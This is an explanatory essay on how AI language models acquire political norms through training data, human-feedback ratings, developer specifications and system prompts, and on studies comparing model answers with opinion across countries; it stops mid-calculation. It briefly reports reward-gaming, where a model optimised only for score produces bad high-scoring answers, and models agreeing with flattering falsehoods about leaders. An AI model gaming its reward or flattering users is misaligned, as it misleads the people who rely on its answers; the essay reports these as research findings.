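# Whose political norms AI models carry, and whether other countries accept them

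## How training gives a model political norms

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in answer to a request. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the models that people use nearly everywhere. Each model treats some political subjects freely and avoids others. These habits come from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, and the rules its developer wrote. Readers and governments in other countries may not share them.

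A user in any country could ask a model to write a one-page flyer criticising the head of state. This is routine political work in many countries, but in others the person who hands out the flyer risks prison. The model could write the flyer, tone it down, add a paragraph defending the ruler, or decline. The developer has to decide which of these it wants. Giving no guidance is also a decision, because the model will still respond in some way. A refusal here means any response that does not do what the user asked, whether the model declines openly or avoids the subject.

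The developer's choice gives the model a political norm, meaning a shared expectation about what people may say about rulers, groups, history or contested public questions. Another country's "acceptance" of that norm can mean that people there use the model, that they approve of its norms, or that their government permits it. One can easily occur without another. For example, a programmer may rely on a foreign chatbot for code all day but dislike how it writes about her king, and her government may block a chatbot whose answers most citizens like.

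### Pretraining text

Developers first pretrain a model to predict very large amounts of text. In the later stages, called post-training, they shape how the model answers and what it refuses. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) describe the pretrained model as a document generator that reflects the biases of its data. Given the first line of a flyer, it continues the way similar documents in its training text do. If most of the text about a certain ruler is praise, the continuation will tend to praise the ruler too.

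Many people wrote that text, so nobody chose its politics as a whole, but the developer does choose the sources. In a summary of its training data, Apple (2026) lists public web pages gathered by its own crawler, licensed and purchased data, open-source data, material from user studies and synthetic data. Web crawling also brings in state media. Engineers can then filter the data, and may deliberately introduce a norm by doing so. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which other researchers wrote a list of trigger phrases and removed the documents most likely to lead a language model to produce them. The resulting model generated less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. Whoever writes such a list decides what counts as harm. The paper also warns that attempts to make models less toxic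 can make them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because the training data associate those groups with toxic language.

### Human-feedback training, step by step

A pretrained model has no settled policy on flyers. To give it one, developers have mostly used human-feedback training (often reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), which rewards a model for the kinds of answers human raters preferred. The version Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had three steps.

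First, raters wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its pretrained model, GPT-3, to imitate them. Next, raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that outputs only a score for a given answer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. No human rated anything in this last step. A penalty kept the model close to the version from the first step, because a model trained only to raise its score learns to produce bad answers that score highly.

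The mathematics is short. Let x and y be two answers to one prompt, and r(x) and r(y) their scores. Reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap r(x) − r(y) grows. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the fit is best when P equals the share of raters who chose x, so the gap equals ln(P / (1 − P)).

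For the last step, call the model before tuning the reference policy, and let β be the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out, is

tuned policy(x) ∝ reference policy(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

A small β makes departure cheap, so differences in score count for more.

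### A worked example

Suppose raters choose between X, a courteous refusal to write the flyer, and Y, the flyer itself. Group A makes up 70% of the raters, and 90% of its members prefer X. Group B makes up the other 30%, and 20% of its members prefer X. When the developer pools the choices, 69% favour the refusal (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69). The reward model therefore learns to score the refusal about 0.80 higher than the flyer (ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.80).

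Now let the reference policy give X and Y equally often, and set β to 0.1. Tuning multiplies the odds of X over Y by exp(8.0), or roughly 3,000. The flyer started as half of all answers and ends as about 0.03% of them, although 80% of group B prefers it, as does 31% of the pool. Other choices by the developer give very different models from the same raters:

| Reward model trained on | Flyers at β = 1 | Flyers at β = 0.5 | Flyers at β = 0.1 |
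|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, pooled | 31% | 17% | 0.03% |
| Group A only | 10% | 1.2% | under one in a billion |
| Group B only | 80% | 94% | over 99.999% |

At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split. At lower values, it turns a majority into near unanimity. Using a separate reward model for each group preserves group B's preference, but a small β suppresses dissent within each group just as thoroughly, and the developer must then decide which users get which model.

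The example assumes that only two answers exist, every rater counts equally, the reward model fits the pair exactly, and tuning reaches the ideal policy. Real systems depart from all of these assumptions to some degree. A reward model fits thousands of prompts at once, so what raters thought about insults or medical advice can affect its score for a flyer. The result also depends on the reference policy giving both answers equally often. If it had produced the flyer 99 times in 100, the same tuning would still have left it in about 3% of answers. A vote also doesn't record how much a rater cared or why, a limitation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale stress. The scores would be the same if group B regarded the flyer as a basic right and group A found it only a little rude.

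Training can also amplify small shifts in raters' preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if raters move from an even split to 53% in favour of one answer, a reward gap of about 0.12 opens. With β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the model giving the favoured answer by 3.3. They are concerned with tired or distressed raters, and they present the effect as a hypothesis whose size in actual systems has not been measured. But the algebra is the same whatever causes the shift, so a sentence in the raters' instructions that moved them equally far would have the same effect.

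### Who the raters are and who instructs them

Public information about raters is scarce and mostly old. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, reports that the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American. Two years later, OpenAI's InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which surveys the documents five leading developers have published about their models, reports that 53% of these contractors were South-East Asian and 17% were American. Chalkidis found no comparable information from OpenAI for GPT-4 and later models, and little from the other developers about how they select raters or the raters' backgrounds.

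According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), developers usually want well-educated raters with excellent English. These requirements exclude most of the world's population. Large companies hire through a few outside vendors, whose workers may be concentrated in particular regions and share the same policies and schedules. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that even a large pool of such raters can provide little independent information. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and judgements within a cluster have a modest correlation of 0.1, the pool provides about as much information as 48 independent raters.

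The way OpenAI ran the project makes it doubtful that InstructGPT absorbed South-East Asian political norms. OpenAI chose contractors with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful answers. It wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Raters recorded on a form whether each answer denigrated a protected class, expressed an opinion or expressed a moral judgement. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first in the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore rank the flyer above the refusal in training and below it in evaluation without changing their views on heads of state. In addition, over 96% of the data was in English.

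A case from 2025 shows even more clearly that raters can apply norms from another country. AppleInsider reports that the contractor Transperfect employs around 200 people in Barcelona to rate answers for Apple's AI products using Apple's guidelines. In September 2025 Politico alleged that Apple had revised its guidelines on diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after Trump's election, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Apple and Transperfect both deny a change of policy, though neither denies that the guidelines change regularly. Even on Apple's account, people in Spain were judging answers on American controversies by a Californian company's manual. One such manual, leaked in April 2025, ran to about 170 pages and was the third version in roughly half a year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters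 Guidelines Leaked* (2025).

Written instructions do not fully determine how raters rank answers, however. Trained InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so they disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons even though they had read the same guidance. Where a manual is silent or vague, raters must rely on something else, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier research in which raters' beliefs and identities influenced which language they labelled toxic. A rater's nationality is best treated as one influence among several, and it probably matters less where the manual is more exact. Developers rarely publish either the manual or the make-up of the rater pool, so outsiders can seldom separate the effects of the two.

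### Model specifications

Some developers now publish a model specification, their written rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician, so a flyer for the general public is acceptable. It forbids content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or demographic groups. One of its examples of an unacceptable request is for posts to stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain by playing on their economic anxieties.

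OpenAI gives each rule one of five levels of authority, in descending order: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The ban on targeted manipulation is at root level, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can lift it. The rule of objectivity is at user level, so it is a default that users can change. If a user asks whether the state should tax the wealthy more, the model should lay out the main views without taking a side, unless the user asks it to argue for one. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide, which the model should say are wrong. OpenAI has separate rules for versions adapted to local law.

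Anthropic trains its Claude models on a specification it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, not to volunteer political opinions, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user wants it. It acknowledges that what people consider appropriate on such topics may vary across regions and cultures. But it also counts persecuting dissidents and journalists, and undermining citizens' ability to communicate freely, as illegitimate uses of power. This is a political norm, which a government breaks if it jails people over flyers. The document acknowledges that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral".

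The developer's employees write these documents, and for the best-known American models, they work at companies in California. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the result. The company also takes public feedback. But Chalkidis found that developers often don't say who chose a model's objectives, and rarely specify which objective should take priority when two conflict. Objectives conflict in the flyer example if a developer regards an illegal flyer as harmful to the user who prints it.

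Models do not always follow the rules their developers write. One reason OpenAI gives is that it tries to keep its specification up to three months ahead of its models. It also says that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, cannot cover every situation, and may affect behaviour in new cases in unintended ways. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed their own developers' rules, using one model to judge another's answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution in 84% of cases and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification in 79%, with lower scores on some key rules, including avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and in each case the judge came from the same developer as the model tested, so the test would miss any misreading of the rules that a company's models share.

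### AI feedback from written principles

A specification can also replace part of the raters' work. In what Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model produces or compares answers using a written principle, and its preferences serve as training data in place of a human's. A related method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the developer's rules before it answers. Chalkidis describes a general move from large human-made datasets towards synthetic ones.

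This shifts influence from the rating pool to whoever writes the principles. The principles for Constitutional AI drew on the United Nations' Declaration of Human Rights and on ideas from AI laboratories. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize one principle, which favors the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive "to a non-western audience", for squeezing many perspectives into a single prompt. Their objection is hard to dispute, because a Thai monarchist and a Nigerian newspaper editor are both non-Western but may want opposite things from the flyer. The judging model also has to predict what such an audience would think, and its prediction comes from its own training, so pretraining text and earlier ratings still influence the result. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could find only one attempt to let the public help write the principles, and it included only US citizens.

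### System prompts and filters

The last norms are added after training through the system prompt, which is text that the company running a chatbot places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company can use it to instruct the model to avoid politics, favour certain sources or decline any request about a named person. Unlike a change to the training data, a new system prompt takes effect at once. OpenAI lets outside companies add their own instructions, which rank below its system-level ones, and Askell and Carlsmith likewise expect Claude to let businesses alter its even-handed defaults within limits. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has promised never to deliberately use system messages to compromise objectivity.

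The original developer of an open-weight model loses this control altogether, because anyone can download, run and alter the model's parameters. Whoever runs the model, which may be a company or a ministry in another country, writes the prompt and can retrain the model.

Filters outside the model block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before the user sees it, so a user may get a refusal that the model didn't write. Contract terms also limit use. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit political campaigning and producing political messages at scale. Its model may write one flyer against a president for a general audience, but a campaign that uses it to produce thousands of flyers breaches the terms.

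## Do models' answers match the opinions of one part of the world?

Researchers can test whose views a model's answers resemble by giving it questions that pollsters have already asked people in many countries. They then measure how closely its answers match those of each country's respondents. They usually find that chatbots answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Many writers go further and conclude that the models hold Western values.

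Anthropic built an early tool of this kind, GlobalOpinionQA, in 2023. In 2024, Tao and colleagues made a comparison using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) summarises a finding from that year that GPT's answers to the survey clustered with those of English-speaking Protestant societies and differed from common opinion in the Philippines and Nigeria.

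### Measuring the distance

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, use a simple measure. For one person and one question,

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

A person's score is the average over all questions, and a country's score is the average over its respondents. Suppose respondents to a two-question survey rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and how important religion is, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all).

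| | Divorce | Religion | Match with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 4 | |
| Person in country A | 8 | 3 | (0.90 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.825 |
| Person in country B | 2 | 1 | (0.30 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.275 |

If these two people were typical, the model would count as much closer to country A.

A model can also score well by choosing answers near the middle of the scale. On the divorce question, an answer of 5 is at most five points from anyone's answer, so it scores at least 0.5, while an answer of 10 can score as low as 0.1. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708), were also the two that tended to pick the midpoint. GPT-5.5 scored 0.581, and part of the difference may come from the other two models' midpoint answers rather than closer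 agreement with the people surveyed.

The result also depends on whether researchers compare the model with individuals or with a national average. If half a country answers 1 and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 then appears to match the country almost perfectly, although its answer is at least four points from everyone's.

### Results from values surveys

In 2026 The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models and plotted the answers on two axes, one running from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on personal freedom. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article at length, interprets the chart as showing most models in the same corner as the Western democracies, but even more secular and with more emphasis on personal freedom. Grok,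 from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception and came out as more traditional. The Economist also gave the models questions from a survey of American voters. According to the post, every model was closer to people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 than to those who voted for Donald Trump.

"Western" describes these results only loosely. The models' answers resemble the views of one side of an American argument, and on some questions they may go further than any Western public does. The Economist tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and its answers also reflected Western values, but from an earlier period. It rated God as extremely important and answered that it was very proud to be a British citizen.

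Where a developer is based seems to affect a model's answers less than one might expect. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One was a 36-item test of moral intuitions about matters such as loyalty, purity and equality. The other had 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and tax cheating are justifiable. The researchers looked at which items each respondent rated above or below their own average, so a habit of rating everything highly did not affect the results.

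All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was a Chinese national, narrowed the gap only slightly.

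Haslett and colleagues chose those 19 questions partly because some others, including ones on security and political regimes, had no answers from Chinese participants. Their result is therefore more about divorce and bribery than about criticism of rulers. They also had to drop five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, from the main survey comparison because these models refused to answer some questions, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts.

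### An audit of personal advice

People ask chatbots what to do about their marriage, but rarely ask them to rate divorce from 1 to 10. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), an audit published in April 2026 by an independent researcher, is based on requests for advice. The researcher wrote ten dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" In one, a woman's new husband expects her to give up her career. In others, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need help, and an employee is sure that a manager is wrong.

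Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every dilemma for users from ten countries. For nine of the countries, Jeripity Venkata used three versions of the prompt: the local language alone, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that sentence. American users got one version, in English with no country named. The models gave 840 responses in total. The paper's abstract counts seven languages, but its list of countries includes nine languages.

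Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Their ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an anchor from the ratings: the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same five-point scale. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than local opinion.

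The average gap was +0.76. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89), and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap of any country (+1.85), and India's was +0.82. Japan had the only negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of a group-minded Japan in the training text. The dilemmas about women's careers and arranged marriage each had a gap of about +1.8. Advice on challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the anchors predicted (−0.26).

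These figures depend heavily on the anchors, which look faulty. The audit identifies each anchor by its question number in the survey's seventh wave. In that wave's questionnaire from the World Values Survey, four of the five numbers belong to questions on other subjects:

| Question | Subject according to the audit | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in life |
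| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

The audit may have misprinted the numbers, but the scaling also looks wrong. Japan's anchor for the two marriage dilemmas is 5.00, which under the audit's stated formula would require every Japanese respondent to choose the same extreme answer. In the data for Japan from the World Values Survey (2023), 80.6% said greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, which converts to about 4.6. The anchors appear to have been stretched to exaggerate the differences between countries.

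This matters most for the two most striking results, Nigeria's +1.85 and Japan's −0.43. The audit's published scores average about 3.9 for the advice to Nigerian users and 3.7 for the advice to Japanese users, while the anchors average about 2.1 and 4.1. Nearly all the contrast between the two countries therefore comes from the anchors. For four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's anchor is 5.00, the top of the scale, so no advice could have produced a positive gap. And because English is the audit's language for Nigeria, a third of the "Nigerian" prompts were in English and named no country, so they gave the models no hint that the user was Nigerian.

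The scores before subtraction are more useful. With the prompt in English and the country named, advice scored 3.05 for India, 3.50 for China and Japan, and 4.40 for Germany. Advice to American users, who named no country, scored 4.23. So the models adjusted to the user's stated country, but their advice still leaned towards the individual nearly everywhere. This conclusion is uncertain because the scoring models were also given the user's country and could have scored the same words differently for an Indian and a German. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the scoring models may share the individualist lean of the models they scored.

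The dilemmas also favour individualist advice. In most of them the user has already said what they want, such as to keep a career, see a therapist or leave a degree course, so even a friend in Lagos might well take the user's side. None of the ten concerns what people may say about their rulers, so the audit provides some evidence about advice on family and work but very little about political norms.

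### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) dealt more directly with politics. *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the study (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). The researchers asked 19 models to "tell me about" each of 3,991 political figures, without mentioning opinions. In a new conversation, each model read its own description and judged what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers repeated this in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported. Because they had tagged every figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation, they could work out which positions each model tended to favour in each language.

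Both the prompt language and the developer's region affected how models described political figures. Prompts in English, French and Spanish produced relatively warm descriptions of figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian prompts produced more favourable descriptions of figures sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union. The difference was largest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models gave more favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

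Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive positions, while Grok favoured those who stressed national sovereignty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was.

This can be consistent with Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models answer like Americans, because the two teams measured different things. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the overall averages before comparing regions, so their results show only relative differences. A Chinese model can describe a Hong Kong activist less warmly than an American model does and still describe him warmly. The studies also covered different subjects. A Chinese model may absorb its view of divorce from text written all over the world, while its developer has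 strong legal reasons to control what it writes about Hong Kong. The Economist's results fit this explanation, since the models agreed on same-sex marriage but split over Taiwan's independence, which the Chinese model firmly opposed. If this explanation is right, a model could have American attitudes to family life and still follow Chinese limits on political speech.

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, tested directly whether models favour their home countries' leaders. Over three days in March 2025, they asked DeepSeek, Grok, the French model Mistral and an OpenAI model to rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on subjects such as the economy and human rights. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, and higher still when the questions were in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. But it consistently rated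 Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among countries and territories. Mistral did not favour Macron. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy highly, though Musk was criticising him at the time.

So DeepSeek leaned towards China only in comparison with its rivals. Its own ratings of world leaders still favoured Western ones. The lean could matter in practice, because when Chang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek and the OpenAI model to start from a more favourable view of a leader, both agreed more readily with flattering falsehoods about that leader.

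### Do these answers amount to values?

Models often give different answers when a question is repeated, whereas someone who holds a value usually gives much the same one. Buyl and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models' answers to direct opinion questions change with the phrasing, and that the order of multiple-choice options affects which one a model picks. Even identical wording can produce different answers. Wightman and colleagues asked every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer each time to 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 to only 15%.

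The standard way to handle variation between runs is to repeat the questions and look for a pattern in the average, which works fairly well for comparing groups. When Wightman and colleagues allowed for this variation, the absolute scores changed a good deal, but the ranking of social groups and countries held up. Repetition cannot correct for a misleading phrasing, though, so a result that holds across several differently worded tests deserves more trust than one large number.

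Forcing models to choose an answer creates another difficulty. When The Economist asked Claude whether schools should teach that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Claude set out the arguments on both sides and declined to choose. An instruction to reply only with a number would have turned that response into an opinion. But allowing models to refuse removes evidence. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models only on questions that all of them had answered, so they dropped eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. Answers to those questions would show political norms most clearly.

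Open-ended tests avoid some of this, because describing a politician or giving advice is closer to what users actually request. But the answers have to be scored, and in both the audit and the work on political figures, a model did the scoring, either the one being tested or another. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, catalogued 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in real conversations. Such a catalogue shows what a model does in use, but can't by itself show how far the model is from any country, because no comparable record exists of what a Nigerian or a Swede would have said in the same conversations.

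The human survey data used in these comparisons also has problems. Wightman and colleagues cite research warning that the World Values Survey's value scales may not mean the same thing outside rich democracies. They also point out that models have probably been trained on the survey and its published results. They used the European Social Survey for that reason.

A model's political answers can also vary with the language of the question, which complicates the idea that it has a single set of values. The Economist, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True, describes work by Hannah Waight and co-authors, who asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. A model whose answers seem liberal in English may therefore give pro-government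 answers in another language.

Despite these objections, several tests with different wording, scoring and models found that answers to moral and social questions are closer to those of secular, educated people in rich countries than to those of most other people. This is a narrower claim than "the model holds Western values", because it describes only behaviour. The pattern matters to users whether or not the models have beliefs, but it does not predict how a given model will respond to a request to criticise a president in Arabic.

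### Differences within a country

National comparisons hide differences of opinion within a country. Within Europe, Wightman and colleagues found that Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst. The gap was about 0.09 on their scale from 0 to 1, larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single social trait. The largest of those gaps, 0.051, was between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People who felt comfortable on their income matched the models better than people who struggled, and people with doctorates matched them better than those with less education. A model whose answers are close to Western opinion overall can still be far from the views of a poor, devout person in a Western country.

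Nationality helps predict how well a person's answers match a model's, even after accounting for social differences such as wealth and religiosity. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample so that all had roughly the same social make-up, the differences between countries' scores barely shrank. For nine of the ten models, country alone explained between 15% and 28% of the variation in how well individuals matched the model. For Mistral Large, it explained 7%. Fifteen social traits together explained a similar amount or less. Country and these traits combined left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

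Country explained much less for most models on a subset of 21 questions about general personal values. National politics and media have more influence on opinions about issues such as immigration, where two people who both value tradition or independence may still disagree completely. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers to their moral questionnaire were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. They took this as a sign of how much values vary within a society. Every model still leaned further towards Americans than the average Chinese answers did, so the main finding held.

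### Should a model match the local majority?

A developer that knew exactly how far its model's answers were from public opinion in every country would still have to decide whether to close the gap.

The best argument for doing so is that models can influence people's political opinions. The Economist cites an experiment by Jillian Fisher and others in which American Democrats who talked with a Republican-leaning model became more likely to take Republican positions, and Republicans who talked with a Democratic-leaning model shifted toward Democratic ones. If a few companies' models lean the same way everywhere, they could gradually pull other societies' opinions in that direction without anyone there having voted for it. Jeripity Venkata fears that advice from such models could make cultures more alike.

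But a user may not share her country's majority opinion. The audit's models already gave more collectivist advice when a user said she was from India. For a woman who has written that she wants to keep her job, that advice may be realistic help with her situation or a stereotype based on her nationality. The audit doesn't show which, because no Indian users judged the advice. Censorship can also partly shape majority opinion, and a model tuned to match that opinion would repeat the state's version of events to the citizens who most need a different one.

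A survey match is also the wrong measure for political norms. Respondents say what they think about divorce, religion or the government, but seldom what a machine should be free to write about these subjects. Someone can revere the king and still think a neighbour should be allowed to print a flyer against him. A match does not show that people use the model or approve of its norms, or that their government permits it. What people say when asked directly about chatbots' answers is separate evidence.

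Defenders of local matching can reply that leaving the model alone isn't neutral either, since it keeps the norms of the developer and the training text. Buyl and colleagues agree, and argue that neutrality is itself culturally defined and that rules enforcing it would be open to political abuse. They would prefer that developers disclose the choices that shape a model's politics, and that many models with different outlooks compete. They add that governments may want to encourage home-grown models that better reflect local views. Competition would give users more choice, but a developer in Lagos would still have to decide whether a model should reflect the average Nigerian's opinion or that of the Nigerian using it.

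## What people in different countries want a chatbot to say

A developer in Lagos could ask Nigerians what they want from a chatbot. Since late 2023, a few research teams have each asked people in several countries to judge actual chatbot answers, and pollsters have asked people in 33 countries what AI should be free to produce. The respondents disagree a great deal, often with people in their own country.

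### Judging chatbot answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something people in their community or country would argue over. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike the InstructGPT raters, the participants had no manual defining a good answer.

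The ranking of the models depended on where the raters came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model from Meta ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These differences may not reflect national tastes, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings of the leading models, and the African participants all came from one country, by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's count. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr, an open-weight model, did well on controversial topics and less well on everyday requests, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

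Even within one country, no model was most people's favourite. In the American sample, which Kirk and colleagues matched to the census, the most popular model had about a 45% chance of being someone's favourite out of four, compared with 25% by chance. When seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked the models versions of "Does God exist?", even people who asked matching questions disagreed about the answers.

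Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Americans as a whole tended to like the chosen model less when the group was 100 American men than when it was a representative sample of 100 Americans. When 100 white Americans chose, Americans on average liked the model slightly more than the representative group's choice, but non-white Americans were worse off. A developer who tunes a model to "Nigerian" preferences also risks improving the national average while making a minority worse off.

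PRISM's participants could rate only what the models happened to write. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, chose the answers that people would compare. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the requests concerned the same two axes as The Economist's chart of models: traditional to secular, and security to personal freedom.

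In all five countries, people's choices averaged out near the balanced answer, but a substantial share of people fell in each corner of the chart. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, personal-freedom corner. Most people (59%) preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model typically gave. The models leaned less towards secular, personal-freedom answers in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional answers.

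If all four candidate answers in human-feedback training decline to write the flyer, the raters' choices cannot show that anyone wanted it. Zhang and colleagues found that 15% of four-answer sets generated in the usual way contained a traditional answer. That rose to 60% when they told a single model to write all four answers with "diverse values". In training experiments that used a judge model in place of human raters, models tuned on the ordinary sets barely moved towards any chosen value, while those tuned on the varied sets beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

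The team used the second method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree instead of treating one person's choice as everyone's.

Before seeing any of the study's chatbot answers, PRISM participants also wrote two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned and published the results in June 2026. Their paper adds detail about the same participants but no second sample. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants asked for, at 49%, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted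 unpopular facts that they thought political correctness suppressed.

About 11% of participants mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will produce. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. More participants, 18%, objected to an AI that pushes opinions or shows bias. Some complained of a Western or "white male eurocentric" outlook and others of a "woke" one. Nobody mentioned democracy. Political limits were not what most people thought of first, but the replies were brief first thoughts, so people may still care about topics they didn't mention.

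### How much of the disagreement is national?

The main results of PRISM and of Zhang and colleagues' survey do not divide disagreement into a national part and an individual part. The calculation is simple for a yes-or-no question. Suppose equal numbers of people answer in two countries, shares p and q say yes, and m is the average of p and q. Then

share of variation between the countries = ((p − q) / 2)² / (m × (1 − m))

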